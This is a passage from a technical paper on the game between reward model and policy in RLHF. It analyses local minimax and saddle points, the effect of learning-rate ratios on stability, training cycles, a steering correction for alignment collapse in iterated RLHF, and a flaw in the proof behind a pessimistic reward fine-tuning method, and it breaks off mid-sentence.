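*Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) uses derivatives instead. If the payoff is curved in every direction at the second mover's best reply, the implicit function theorem makes that reply a smooth function of the first mover's weights. Substituting the reply into the payoff leaves a function of those weights alone. At a *differential Stackelberg equilibrium*, this function's gradient is zero and its curvature strictly has the sign needed for a local optimum. In a zero-sum game where the reward model moves first, such an equilibrium is a local minimax point that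 meets the strict second-order conditions below.

Their definition also covers games where the two players have different losses, which regularization can cause. A game with a KL penalty on the policy or weight decay on the reward model can still be treated as zero-sum, because each term depends on only one player's weights and can be added to the common payoff without changing the other player's gradient. A term that depends on both networks but enters only one of the losses makes the game non-zero-sum, and the zero-sum tests no longer apply without modification.

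### Inclusions and existence

A point is a local saddle point exactly when it is both a local minimax and a local maximin point. Zhang, Poupart and Yu show that if the payoff is convex in the reward and concave in the policy, these local notions coincide and agree with the global saddle point. With neural networks, the payoff is rarely convex-concave in the weights, so the local notions can differ from one another and from the global saddle point.

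Some payoffs, such as $\sin(x+y)$, have no local saddle. Every pair with $x+y=\pi/2$ is still a local minimax point, because when the reward changes $x$, the policy can restore the payoff to 1 by changing $y$ by the opposite amount. The pairs with $x+y=-\pi/2$ are local maximin points for the same reason, with the roles reversed.

Even where global solutions exist, gradient steps may move away from them. Jin and colleagues use the payoff $0.2xy-\cos y$ with $x$ between −1 and 1 and $y$ between $-2\pi$ and $2\pi$. At $x=0$ the policy has two equally good replies, $\pi$ and $-\pi$. Moving $x$ in either direction makes a reply near one of them more valuable, so the best reward is $x=0$. But at the pair $(0,\pi)$ the derivative with respect to $x$ is $0.2\pi$, about 0.63, so a descent step moves the reward away from $x=0$. The pair isn't stationary, so it can't be a local minimax point.

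The max-min policy can have the same problem. In the quartic example above, the policy-first solutions are $x=\pm1$ with $y=0$, where the derivative with respect to $y$ is $\pm1$. The only stationary point is $x=y=0$, and its policy is the max-min policy only because the payoff is symmetric. If we add $0.2x^3$ to the payoff, $x=y=0$ is still the only stationary point and still solves the reward-first problem, but the max-min policy moves to about $y=-0.22$. The worst-case payoff is −0.57 at $y=0$ and −0.29 at the max-min policy. Any run that converges in this game therefore reaches a policy with a shortfall of 0.28, whatever the step sizes.

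There may also be no local minimax point. For example, $y^2-2xy$ has none when both variables lie between −1 and 1. The payoff curves upward in $y$, so the policy's local best replies can only be $y=1$ or $y=-1$. Against $y=1$, the reward model raises $x$ to 1, where $y=1$ is no longer a local best reply. The same happens at $y=-1$ with the signs reversed.

A KL penalty rules out some of these cases, but only for the reward-first order. Jin and colleagues prove that a global minimax point is also a local one if the payoff is strongly concave around the policy's local best replies and all of these are global best replies. The KL penalty provides both conditions when the payoff is treated as a function of the policy's probabilities. A policy-first version would need the payoff to be strongly convex around the reward model's local minima, and all of these to be global. Nothing in the usual training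 setup gives a neural reward model either property.

### Second-order tests

The first step is to measure both gradients at the stopping point. A level loss curve is not enough to infer that they are small, because even approximate stationary points of smooth nonconvex-nonconcave games are still difficult to find without extra assumptions (Dong, Yao and Zhang, 2026, *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods*).

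Both gradients should be near zero if the reward model is unconstrained and a loss term penalizes poor fit to the data. If the reward model must stay inside the confidence set, its worst case often lies on the boundary, where its gradient needn't be zero. The condition there is that no permitted change to the reward model lowers the payoff to first order. *A Dual Method for Minimax Quadratic Programming* (2025) uses an extension of the local minimax definition in which the second mover faces constraints, as the reward model does when the policy moves first. The tests below are for the unconstrained case.

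Let $A$ be the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) of $f$ in the reward weights, $B$ the one in the policy weights, and $C$ the mixed second derivatives, with rows for the reward weights. If the reward model moves by $u$ and the policy by $v$ from a stationary point, the payoff changes by about

$$\tfrac12u^{\top}Au+u^{\top}Cv+\tfrac12v^{\top}Bv.$$

When $B$ is negative definite (all eigenvalues below zero), the policy's best reply to $u$ is $v=-B^{-1}C^{\top}u$. Substituting it gives $\tfrac12u^{\top}S_wu$, where

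$$S_w=A-CB^{-1}C^{\top}$$

is the *Schur complement*. It is the curvature that the reward model faces once the policy has replied. The second term can only add curvature, so $S_w$ may be positive definite when $A$ is not. If the payoff is strongly concave in the second mover's variables, $S_w$ is also the Hessian of the value function $M$, which *A Single-Loop Regularized Newton Method for Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization* (2026) uses to classify points. For the policy-first order, the corresponding matrix is $S_\theta=B-C^{\top}A^{-1}C$.

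| Type of stationary point | Ruled out if | Confirmed if |
|---|---|---|
| Local saddle | $A$ has a negative eigenvalue or $B$ a positive one | $A$ positive definite, $B$ negative definite |
| Local minimax (reward-first) | $B$ has a positive eigenvalue, or $B$ is negative definite and $S_w$ has a negative eigenvalue | $B$ negative definite, $S_w$ positive definite |
| Local maximin (policy-first) | $A$ has a negative eigenvalue, or $A$ is positive definite and $S_\theta$ has a positive eigenvalue | $A$ positive definite, $S_\theta$ negative definite |

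It makes sense to check $A$ first, because a single negative eigenvalue of $A$ rules out both the local saddle and the policy-first solution. An eigenvalue of exactly zero can make the test inconclusive. For example, $\sin(x+y)$ has a local minimax point at $x+y=\pi/2$, but the table neither confirms nor rules it out, because all three second derivatives are −1 and $S_w=0$.

These second-order tests treat the payoff as quadratic, so passing one is evidence only about a neighbourhood of the point. Zhang, Poupart and Yu prove that when a payoff is exactly quadratic and both players are unrestricted, every local minimax point is a global one. If such a game has both local minimax and local maximin points, it also has a global saddle point. Neither result extends to general payoffs. The quartic example has global solutions for both orders but no saddle point. The payoff $x^3-x-y^2$ has a local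 minimax point at $x=1/\sqrt3$, $y=0$, although the reward model could lower the payoff without limit by making $x$ very negative.

### A game with two responses

Suppose the policy gives two responses with probabilities $\tfrac12+q$ and $\tfrac12-q$, and the reference policy gives each half the time. Let the reward parameter $z$ be the first response's reward minus the second's. The expected reward relative to the reference is then $qz$. The KL divergence from the reference is $2q^2$ to second order, and it has weight $b$ in the payoff.

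The reward network adds a term of its own. Imagine one recorded comparison, on a different prompt, where the network gives the preferred response a lead of $kz^2$. The data-fit loss is $\log(1+\exp(-kz^2))$, or $\log2-kz^2/2$ to second order. This loss is convex in the lead but curves downward in the parameter $z$, so the reward model fits better if $z$ moves away from zero in either direction. Leaving out the constant, the local payoff is

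$$f(q,z)=-2bq^2+qz-\tfrac12kz^2.$$

The origin is stationary, with $A=-k$, $B=-4b$, $C=1$ and $S_w=\frac{1}{4b}-k$. It is therefore a strict local minimax point exactly when $4bk<1$. With $b=0.1$ and $k=1$, $S_w$ is 1.5. If the reward model moves to $z$, the policy's best reply is $q=2.5z$, which brings the payoff to $0.75z^2$. A smaller reply of $q=0.57z$ still keeps the payoff from falling below zero, so $h(\delta)=0.57\delta$ works in the definition.

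The origin is not a local saddle or a local maximin point, though. If the policy stays at $q=0$, the payoff is $-0.5z^2$, and changing the reward in either direction lowers it.

| $b$ | $k$ | $A$ | $B$ | $S_w$ | The origin is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1 | 1 | −0.4 | 3.5 | a local saddle |
| 0.1 | 1 | −1 | −0.4 | 1.5 | a local minimax point only |
| 0.3 | 1 | −1 | −1.2 | −0.17 | neither minimax nor maximin |

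In the last row, the larger KL weight holds the policy closer to the reference, so the policy's response is too weak to keep a change in the reward model from improving the reward model's objective. This may be surprising, since a larger KL weight usually makes training better behaved.

### The asymmetry between the two orders

For any positive $b$, if the origin is a local maximin point, it is also a local saddle. This follows from the definitions and holds more generally. Suppose the payoff is smooth and concave in the policy's probabilities $\pi$, the policy is unrestricted, and $(\pi^*,w^*)$ is a local maximin point with every probability above zero.

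1. By definition, $w^*$ is a local minimum of $f(\pi^*,\cdot)$.
2. Local maximin points in the interior are stationary, so no small change of probabilities improves the payoff against $w^*$ to first order.
3. Because $f(\cdot,w^*)$ is concave, $\pi^*$ is then a best reply to $w^*$ among all policies.

Together, 1 and 3 mean that the pair is a local saddle point. If the payoff stays smooth up to the boundary, Zhang, Poupart and Yu's first-order condition for constrained problems extends the argument to policies that give some responses zero probability.

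The argument fails for the reward-first order. Concavity still makes the policy a best reply to $w^*$, but the definition only requires $w^*$ to be a good choice after the policy has replied. With the policy held fixed, $w^*$ may be a local maximum of the payoff, as in the two-response game with $b=0.1$ and $k=1$. In that case the payoff at the stopping point overstates the policy's worst-case payoff, since a slightly different reward model would give a lower one.

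The asymmetry also explains the quartic example. Its payoff is linear in the policy and has no local saddle, so it can't have a local maximin point either. The max-min policy exists, but it doesn't form a stationary pair with either of its worst rewards.

For a neural policy, concavity holds in the probabilities but not in the weights. The result still holds if small changes in the weights can produce every small change in the probabilities, because a zero gradient in the weights then implies a zero gradient in the probabilities. It can fail when the policy gives nearly all its probability to one response, because the gradient in the weights is then close to zero even if another response has a higher reward.

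Training sometimes stops at points that solve the game for only one order of moves. Fiez and colleagues trained generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces samples and a discriminator tries to tell them from real data. Simultaneous gradient steps sometimes converged to Stackelberg equilibria that were not Nash equilibria, and both networks performed well there. This is only weak reassurance for the reward–policy game, because the generator, which people keep after training, moves first in those equilibria, while the policy, which people keep in the reward–policy game, moves second at a reward-first solution.

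### Running the tests on large networks

The Hessian of a policy with 7 billion weights has about $5\times10^{19}$ entries, too many to store, but the tests only require its products with vectors. To multiply the Hessian by a vector $v$, we take the gradient, form its inner product with $v$ and differentiate again, which takes as much compute as a few ordinary gradient computations. The Lanczos method then estimates the largest and smallest eigenvalues from a sequence of such products.

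To multiply $S_w$ by a vector $u$, one computes $C^{\top}u$, solves $Bs=C^{\top}u$ by the conjugate gradient method, which again uses only products with $B$, and returns $Au-Cs$. If the solver finds a direction of positive curvature, $B$ isn't negative definite and the point is not a local minimax point.

Estimating the matrix $B$ takes extra care because the payoff is an average over responses sampled from the policy. The usual policy-gradient loss, log-probability times reward, has the correct gradient but the wrong second derivatives. Weighting each response in a fixed batch by $\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\theta^*}(y)$ gives unbiased estimates of both at $\theta^*$.

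Sampling noise can also produce spurious negative eigenvalues, since a search for the smallest eigenvalue favors directions where the noise happens to be negative. Estimating the curvature again along the direction found, using fresh samples, corrects for this. If the curvature is still clearly negative, that is good evidence against the solution. Finding no negative eigenvalue is weaker evidence in its favor, because Lanczos can miss one when it stops early.

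Flat directions are harder to deal with. The overall level of the rewards does not affect the payoff, so a reward model with a bias on its output always has at least one direction of zero curvature. Over-parametrized reward models have many more, namely the weight changes that do not alter the reward of any relevant response. If $u$ is such a direction, then $Au=0$ and $C^{\top}u=0$, so $u^{\top}S_wu=0$. Neither $A$ nor $S_w$ can then be positive definite, so no entry in the "confirmed" column of the table can hold.

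Exactly flat directions are harmless, and one can leave them out when they are known, for instance by fixing the output bias. Nearly flat directions are harder because sampling error in a small curvature can change the test's result. A reward direction with curvature 0.001 and a mixed derivative of 0.1 with some policy direction contributes $0.1^2/0.001=10$ to the term $C^{\top}A^{-1}C$. If the estimated curvature were 0.002, the contribution would be 5, and if it were slightly negative, the test would not apply.

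*Two-timescale Extragradient for Finding Local Minimax Points* (Chae, Kim and Kim, 2023) addresses flat directions of the second mover and mentions over-parametrized training as an example. Its *restricted* Schur complement replaces the inverse with a pseudo-inverse and leaves out the first mover's directions to which the second mover can reply along a flat direction, because such a reply changes the payoff by more than a second-order term. If $h(\delta)/\delta$ stays bounded and the remaining directions show curvature of the wrong sign, the point is not a local minimax point. With the players swapped, the same test applies when the policy moves first and the reward model has flat directions.

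For the payoff $-x^2+xy^3$ from Zhang, Poupart and Yu, the origin is a local minimax point under the original definition, but the condition on $h$ excludes it. To make up for a reward change of 0.001, the policy has to move by 0.1, a hundred times as far, and the ratio grows without limit as the change shrinks. It seems reasonable not to count such a point as a solution. *Calm local optimality for couple-constrained minimax problems* (Ma and Ye, 2025) develops a related refinement, *calm* local minimax points, with first- and second-order conditions that also cover nonsmooth payoffs.

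## Which points each update schedule can settle on

The second-order tests use only the payoff near the stopping point. Whether training can settle there also depends on how fast each network updates, because training can converge to a point under one schedule but move away from it under another.

### Linear stability

Let $\gamma$ be the speed ratio, the policy's step size divided by the reward model's. One round of gradient descent–ascent is then

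$$w\leftarrow w-s\,\nabla_w f(\theta,w),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\gamma s\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta,w).$$

Taking $\gamma$ policy steps for every reward step has nearly the same effect when the steps are small. Suppose the networks are slightly off a stationary point, by $u$ in the reward weights and $v$ in the policy weights. With the second derivatives $A$, $B$ and $C$ from the previous section, one round multiplies the deviation $(u,v)$ by $I+sM_\gamma$, where

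$$M_\gamma=\begin{pmatrix}-A&-C\\ \gamma C^{\top}&\gamma B\end{pmatrix}.$$

Repeated rounds shrink the deviation if $|1+s\lambda|<1$ for every eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $M_\gamma$. A small enough step size $s$ meets this condition exactly when every eigenvalue has a negative real part, and the point is then *linearly stable*. Imaginary parts make the path spiral and lower the limit on the step size, since $s$ must stay below $-2\,\mathrm{Re}(\lambda)/|\lambda|^2$ for every $\lambda$.

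Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) prove in *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization* that descent–ascent with a small step and random starting weights converges to an unstable point with probability zero. So if a run has converged, we can assume that the point is stable or on the borderline between stable and unstable.

We can check this on a large network because multiplying $M_\gamma$ by a vector takes one Hessian-vector product of the payoff, after which we flip the sign of the reward part and multiply the policy part by $\gamma$. The Arnoldi method, which generalizes Lanczos to non-symmetric matrices, then uses these products to estimate the eigenvalue with the largest real part.

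### Stable points at a fixed speed ratio

Strict local saddles are stable at every speed ratio. To see why, follow the weighted distance $\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2/\gamma$. For very small steps, half its rate of change is

$$-u^{\top}Au-u^{\top}Cv+v^{\top}C^{\top}u+v^{\top}Bv\ =\ -u^{\top}Au+v^{\top}Bv.$$

The terms with $C$ cancel because the game is zero-sum, and the remaining terms are negative because $A$ is positive definite and $B$ is negative definite. Stability can fail when the saddle isn't strict. For the payoff $xy$, each round with step size $s$ multiplies the squared distance from the saddle by $1+s^2$, so the iterates spiral outwards however small the step is.

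Equal-speed updates can also converge to points that are not local saddles. Daskalakis and Panageas give the payoff $-\tfrac18x^2-\tfrac12y^2+0.6xy$, where $x$ stands for the reward and $y$ for the policy. At equal speeds the eigenvalues at the origin are −0.2 and −0.55, so nearby runs converge there. The origin is not a local saddle, because with the policy fixed, the reward model can lower the payoff by moving in either direction. It does solve the reward-first problem, since $S_w=0.11$ is positive. Jin and colleagues credit Mazumdar and Ratliff with the same finding for games with more players and separate losses.

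If each player has a single weight, every strictly stable point is a solution under at least one of the two orders, but with more weights, a strictly stable point may be a solution under neither. In the table below, the payoff in the last row is the sum of the payoffs in the two rows above it, with separate weights for each.

| The point solves | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ | Stable when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
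| both orders (saddle) | 1 | −1 | 0.6 | always |
| reward-first only | −1/4 | −1 | 0.6 | $\gamma>1/4$ |
| policy-first only | 1 | 1/4 | 0.6 | $\gamma<4$ |
| neither | −1/4 and 1 | −1 and 1/4 | 0.6 in each | $1/4<\gamma<4$ |

Jin and colleagues prove that for every fixed ratio $\gamma$, some payoff has a strict local minimax point that is unstable, and some payoff has a stable point that solves neither order. The case in the last row can't occur if every small change to the policy's probabilities is possible, because the payoff is concave in those probabilities and so $B$ can't have a positive eigenvalue at a stationary point. This guarantee doesn't extend to more restricted policies.

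### Very fast second movers

As $\gamma$ grows, the eigenvalues of $M_\gamma$ separate into two groups. One group approaches $\gamma$ times the eigenvalues of $B$ and describes the policy adjusting to a nearly fixed reward model. The other approaches the eigenvalues of $-S_w$ and describes the reward model changing slowly while the policy stays close to its local best response. When $\gamma$ is large enough, all the eigenvalues have negative real parts if $B$ is negative definite and $S_w$ is positive definite, which are the strict conditions for a local minimax point.

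Jin and colleagues prove that, in the limit of large $\gamma$, the stable points are the strict local minimax points, plus possibly some points where $B$ is singular. Each strict local minimax point is therefore stable above some finite ratio, while any other stationary point with an invertible $B$ stops being strictly stable above some finite ratio. These thresholds differ from point to point, and the theorem gives no value that works for all games. Fiez and Ratliff give a separate local analysis of finite ratios.

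In the two-response game from the previous section, the threshold is easy to calculate. There $A=-k$, $B=-4b$ and $C=1$, so

$$M_\gamma=\begin{pmatrix}k&-1\\ \gamma&-4b\gamma\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues have negative real parts when the trace, $k-4b\gamma$, is negative and the determinant, $\gamma(1-4bk)$, is positive. The determinant condition is $S_w>0$ again. The trace condition is new and requires

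$$\gamma>\frac{k}{4b}.$$

With $b=0.1$ and $k=1$, the run settles at the origin only if the policy moves more than 2.5 times as fast as the reward model. At equal speeds, it spirals away. At a speed ratio of $\gamma=5$, it spirals in if the reward step is below 1/3. At $\gamma=2.6$, the reward step has to be below about 0.026, so a run just past the threshold may still fail to settle because its reward step is too large.

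The threshold depends on the choice of parameters $q$ and $z$. If the policy's weight is instead a logit $\vartheta$, so that the first response has probability $\sigma(\vartheta)$, then $q\approx\vartheta/4$ near the origin, which divides $B$ by 16 and raises the threshold from 2.5 to 40. The ratio of two learning rates is therefore hard to interpret for real networks, especially with an optimizer such as Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately. It is more useful to vary the ratio, for example by continuing from a checkpoint at several ratios and checking whether the run stays where it was.

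### Choosing which network to train faster

People often train the policy nearly to convergence between reward model updates. This makes $\gamma$ large and leads to reward-first solutions, which don't have the max-min guarantee. Fast reward steps are the better choice in principle, because they make $\gamma$ small and lead to policy-first solutions.

A faster reward model, however, adds no useful stopping points. The previous section showed that, because of concavity in the policy's probabilities, every policy-first solution where training can settle is also a local saddle. Strict local saddles are already stable at every ratio. The only effect of a faster reward model is to destabilize points that solve just the reward-first problem, and if the game has no local saddle, training then cannot settle anywhere.

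To see what happens then, add $\tfrac14z^4$ to the two-response payoff, which keeps the reward model from moving off without limit:

$$f(q,z)=-0.2q^2+qz-\tfrac12z^2+\tfrac14z^4.$$

The origin is the only stationary point. If we ignore the bounds on $q$ and take very small steps, every run ends at the origin when $\gamma>2.5$, and every run that starts away from the origin ends in a cycle when $\gamma<2.5$.

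A run can also converge to a policy other than the max-min policy. As in the earlier quartic example, $q=0$ is the max-min policy only by symmetry, and adding $0.2z^3$ moves the max-min policy away from the only stationary point. When the policy updates fast enough ($\gamma$ above 2.8), every run still converges to the origin, which now has a shortfall of about 0.27. No speed ratio makes a run converge to the max-min policy.

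### Runs that never settle

In the extreme case, each player trains to convergence before the other moves. Without averaging, a run in the three-response game then repeats the earlier cycle of best replies, A, $r_2$, B, $r_1$. The policy never switches to S, because A or B always earns more. Every policy in the cycle has a shortfall of 1.2. A policy that gives A and B equally often has a shortfall of only 0.2, so an average over the cycle can be much better than any checkpoint from it.

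Smaller updates can cycle too. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, give an example where the policy maximizes a reward under a safety constraint. The policy's opponent is the weight on that constraint rather than a reward model, but the training problem has the same form. There are two responses, with rewards 1 and 0, and the constraint allows the first at most 30% of the time. The reference policy already gives the first response 30% of the time, which is optimal. With a KL weight of 0.05 and a step size of 0.6 for both players, standard updates oscillate and diverge, while the example converges under *optimistic* updates, which correct each step with a prediction of the next gradient.

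The step size seems to be the cause. Linearizing at the optimum shows that deviations grow by about 2% per round when both players move at the same time and the policy takes natural-gradient steps, which measure distance by the change in its output distribution. The deviations would shrink if the steps were below 0.24 or if the players took turns. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model with the standard and optimistic updates, and the standard one ended with worse safety scores. They deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make the standard method unstable, so the comparison shows that the optimistic update can stabilize a badly tuned run, but not how often well-tuned runs need it.

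Optimism also doesn't narrow the set of points where training can settle. Daskalakis and Panageas prove that, for small steps, every point that is stable under descent–ascent is also stable under the optimistic version, which has some additional stable points. They tested both methods on a random polynomial game with five variables per player and a local saddle placed at the origin. From 10,000 random starts, descent–ascent reached the saddle 79.3% of the time and the optimistic version 87%.

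Smaller steps don't remove every cycle either. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, study the payoff $xy+\varepsilon(\tfrac12y^2-\tfrac14y^4)$, which is the quartic game with the players' roles exchanged and no KL penalty. For small $\varepsilon$, a cycle near the circle of radius 1.15 attracts the surrounding runs, although the cycle contains no stationary points. They call such a set a *spurious attractor*. Their theorem covers a large family of methods with shrinking steps, including descent–ascent, optimistic and extra-gradient updates, alternating updates, and schedules with any fixed number of steps per player. Once any of these methods comes close enough to an attractor with small enough steps, it converges to the attractor with high probability, even if the gradients are noisy. In simulations, Adam also failed on the same payoffs.

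In another of their examples, an unstable cycle surrounds a stable solution and pushes away runs that approach from outside. A second, attracting cycle lies further out. The solution passes the local tests, but a run would have to start very close to it to reach it. Averaging the weights over time doesn't fix this in general, because the average can settle at a point that isn't stationary.

All these payoffs have only two variables, and Hsieh and colleagues say it is an open question whether such cycles occur in large-scale training. They also report that Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved that no method can always reach a stationary point of a constrained min-max game in polynomial time. This is a worst-case result, so any particular run may still succeed, but it is unrealistic to expect a fast schedule that works for every game.

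### Recognizing a cycle in the training curves

When the reward model moves much faster than the policy in the quartic game with its KL penalty, the reward model stays for a while in one of its two local minima. The policy shifts probability towards the response this reward favors, and the recorded payoff climbs slowly from −0.70 to 0.05. At $q=0.385$ that local minimum disappears. The reward model moves to the other one within a few policy steps, the payoff falls back to −0.70, and the policy starts to shift the other way.

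The training curve then has long gains followed by sudden drops. In this game, keeping the checkpoint with the highest recorded payoff, just before a drop, selects the policy with the lowest worst-case payoff in the cycle, −0.70, compared with −0.25 at the max-min policy.

When the two networks move at similar speeds, the oscillation is smoother and easier to miss. For the payoff $xy$, the average over a circular orbit is exactly 0, the same as the payoff at the saddle. Heavy smoothing therefore makes the payoff curve of a cycling run look as flat as that of a converged run. Gradient norms are more informative because they don't go to zero on a cycle, but with small batches, sampling noise can hide the difference between the two runs.

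Comparing against old checkpoints is a better way to tell cycling from random fluctuation. In a cycle, a policy scores well against reward models from slightly earlier in training and badly against slightly later ones. The KL divergence from an old checkpoint also rises and then falls, because the policy becomes similar to that checkpoint again after a full period. Random fluctuation doesn't usually produce either pattern.

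If a run cycles, halving both step sizes helps to identify the cause. Instability from large steps goes away, while an attracting cycle keeps its size and takes about twice as many steps. Raising the policy's speed may also stop the cycle, but the run may then have settled at a reward-first solution, which is little evidence of how large the shortfall is.

### When the policy can ignore the reward model's reaction

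In the policy-first problem, changing the policy also changes the worst reward. The policy gradient in descent–ascent treats the reward model as fixed, and it may look as if this leaves something out. It doesn't if the reward model is already at its worst case. Let $w^*(\theta)$ be the only worst reward for $\theta$, and suppose it changes smoothly. By the chain rule, the gradient of $m(\theta)=\min_w f(\theta,w)$ is

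$$\nabla m(\theta)=\nabla_\theta f(\theta,w^*)+\Big(\frac{dw^*}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_w f(\theta,w^*).$$

At an unconstrained minimum, $\nabla_w f=0$, so the second term disappears. *Danskin's theorem* gives the same result without assuming that $w^*$ changes smoothly. It also applies when the reward model is on the boundary of its confidence set, where $\nabla_w f$ needn't be zero, as long as the set is compact and doesn't depend on the policy. The confidence set depends only on the recorded comparisons, so it doesn't change with the policy.

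If several rewards tie as the worst, $m$ may have a kink. Its slope in any direction is then the smallest of the payoff's slopes under the tied rewards. In the quartic game, the two worst rewards for $q=0$ give opposite gradients in $q$, and following either one lowers the worst-case payoff.

The theorem also requires the globally worst reward. At $q=0.3$, a reward model in the local minimum near $z=0.79$ gives a gradient of 0.67, so the policy increases $q$. The worst reward, near $z=-1.13$, gives a gradient of −1.25, so the policy should decrease $q$. This inner error sends the policy in the wrong direction even though the reward model has converged. If the reward model is close to the global minimum, the error in the policy gradient is at most proportional to the distance between the model's weights and the weights at that minimum.

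### Iterated RLHF and the missing steering term

Danskin's theorem does not apply to iterated RLHF, where people retrain the reward model on comparisons of the current policy's responses. The reward model then minimizes its prediction error instead of the policy's payoff, so the game isn't zero-sum. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyze this game with the policy as first mover. Let $G(\theta,w)$ be the reward model's loss on the policy's responses and $w^*(\theta)$ its minimizer. The full gradient of the policy's objective is

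$$\nabla_\theta f(\theta,w^*)\ -\ \big(\nabla^2_{w\theta}G\big)^{\top}\big(\nabla^2_{ww}G\big)^{-1}\nabla_w f(\theta,w^*).$$

The second part, the *steering term*, measures how the policy's responses change the next reward model and how that changes the policy's score. If $G$ were the same function as $f$, $\nabla_w f$ would be zero at $w^*$ and the steering term would be zero too, as in Danskin's theorem. In iterated RLHF the term generally isn't zero, but standard training leaves it out.

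Omitting it can cause what Gauthier and colleagues call *alignment collapse*. The policy finds responses that the reward model overrates, these responses fill the next training set, and retraining on them reinforces the errors. The steering term works against this by lowering the effective reward of responses that the current model overrates. With a squared-error loss and several approximations, the correction for a response $y$ is

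$$-\big(r_w(y)-U(y)\big)\,\|\nabla_w r_w(y)\|^2,$$

where $U(y)$ is its true value. The correction is therefore largest where the reward model is badly wrong and where one more training example would change its score a lot.

Gauthier and colleagues first tried this in a ten-dimensional problem with a known optimum and a small neural reward model. Standard training moved towards the optimum and then drifted away, while training with the correction reached it. The correction used the true values, which nobody has in practice. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true values, and a larger model substantially improved standard training.

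They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with 1 billion parameters, for 500 rounds. In each round the policy wrote eight responses to a prompt and was trained on the one with the highest score. A frozen Llama model supplied the preferences, and they trained only the last layer of the reward model. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the results on the 817 questions of the TruthfulQA benchmark.

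| Correction, compared with standard training | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the frozen model's preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.22% |
| Estimates the error from successive reward models | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.63% |

The larger gain depends on consulting the source of the preferences while choosing responses, which gives that version information unavailable in standard training. The second version is more realistic, but its advantage is small, with a win rate of 52.5% when ties count as half a win. The reported p-value of 0.029 accounts for chance differences between questions but not between training runs. Both versions also replace the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix, so the experiment tests a rough substitute for the steering term. The derivation assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, which Gauthier and colleagues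 acknowledge doesn't hold globally for large neural reward models.

In an adversarial run with fixed comparisons, where the reward model minimizes the same payoff that the policy maximizes, a nearly exact reward step makes the steering term negligible. If new comparisons of the policy's own responses enter the reward model's loss during training, the data-fit term also depends on the policy. The steering term can then matter again, and a policy gradient that ignores it may point in the wrong direction even when the reward model has fully converged.

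## Auditing methods that optimize the reward model first

A policy that updates much faster than the reward model leads training towards reward-first solutions. At the extreme, some methods compute the policy's best reply to each reward model they try, so that only the reward model needs gradient steps. This makes training simpler. But the max-min guarantee applies to the policy-first problem, so claiming it for a reward-first method requires showing why the order doesn't matter. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) claim it for a reward-first method called Pessimistic Reward Fine-Tuning (PET). Their proof is short enough to check step by step.

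### How PET works

PET gets its policies from best-of-$n$ sampling: draw $n$ responses from a fixed base model, score them with the reward model $r$, and return the one with the highest score. Call this policy $b_r$. It needs no training, since a new reward model immediately gives a new policy. Let $\mathcal G$ be the reward class and $\Pi_n$ the set of policies $b_r$ for all $r$ in $\mathcal G$. PET's objective is

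$$\min_{r\in\mathcal G}\ \max_{\pi\in\Pi_n} f(\pi,r),\qquad f(\pi,r)=J(\pi;r)-J(\pi_{\rm ref};r)+\beta\bar L(r).$$

The inner maximum is easy to find because all policies in $\Pi_n$ choose from the same random candidates. None can score higher under $r$ than $b_r$, the policy that picks the highest-scoring candidate, so $b_r$ is the best reply to $r$ and the remaining problem is to minimize $h(r)=f(b_r,r)$. By Danskin's theorem with the players swapped, the gradient of $h$ is the gradient of $f$ in $r$ with the policy held fixed at $b_r$. Each PET step is therefore an ordinary adversarial reward step against the current best-of-$n$ policy.

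The full pipeline has three steps:

1. Fit an ordinary reward model to the comparisons.
2. Fine-tune it with PET.
3. Freeze it and optimize a policy against it, either by best-of-$n$ sampling or with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

Xu and colleagues leave out the KL penalty. They argue that the adversarial reward model already provides pessimism, and that adding a KL penalty excludes good policies.

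Their Theorem 3.3 assumes that rewards lie between $-M$ and $M$, that $\mathcal G$ contains the true reward $r^\star$, and that $\beta$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt N$. Let $\hat r$ solve the min-max problem and let $\hat\pi=b_{\hat r}$. For any policy $\pi$ in $\Pi_n$ that the data cover, the theorem gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi;r^\star)-J(\hat\pi;r^\star)\ \le\ \frac{(1+e^{M})^2\,(C(\pi)^2+1)}{4}\sqrt{\frac{6\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{N}}.$$

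This is the same kind of bound that holds for max-min policies, with a coverage coefficient $C(\pi)$ for the comparator only.

### The step that needs a saddle point

The proof splits the left side into three differences:

$$\big[J(\pi;r^\star)-J(\pi;\hat r)\big]+\big[J(\pi;\hat r)-J(\hat\pi;\hat r)\big]+\big[J(\hat\pi;\hat r)-J(\hat\pi;r^\star)\big].$$

Coverage controls the first. The second is at most zero because $\hat\pi$ is the best reply to $\hat r$. For the third, Xu and colleagues use the inequality $f(\hat\pi,\hat r)\le f(\hat\pi,r^\star)$, which holds if $\hat r$ is the worst reward for $\hat\pi$. But $\hat r$ minimizes $h$, and this gives only

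$$f(\hat\pi,\hat r)\ \le\ f(b_{r^\star},r^\star).$$

The right side is at least $f(\hat\pi,r^\star)$, since $b_{r^\star}$ is the best reply to $r^\star$. So this inequality is weaker than the one required.

The proof in effect treats $(\hat\pi,\hat r)$ as a saddle point. Xu and colleagues don't mention exchanging min and max or give a condition that would justify it. They adapted the argument from Liu and colleagues, who needed a convex-like reward class and a KL penalty to extend their bound to the reward-first problem. PET assumes nothing about the shape of the reward class and drops the penalty.

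We can repair the bound by adding a term. Let

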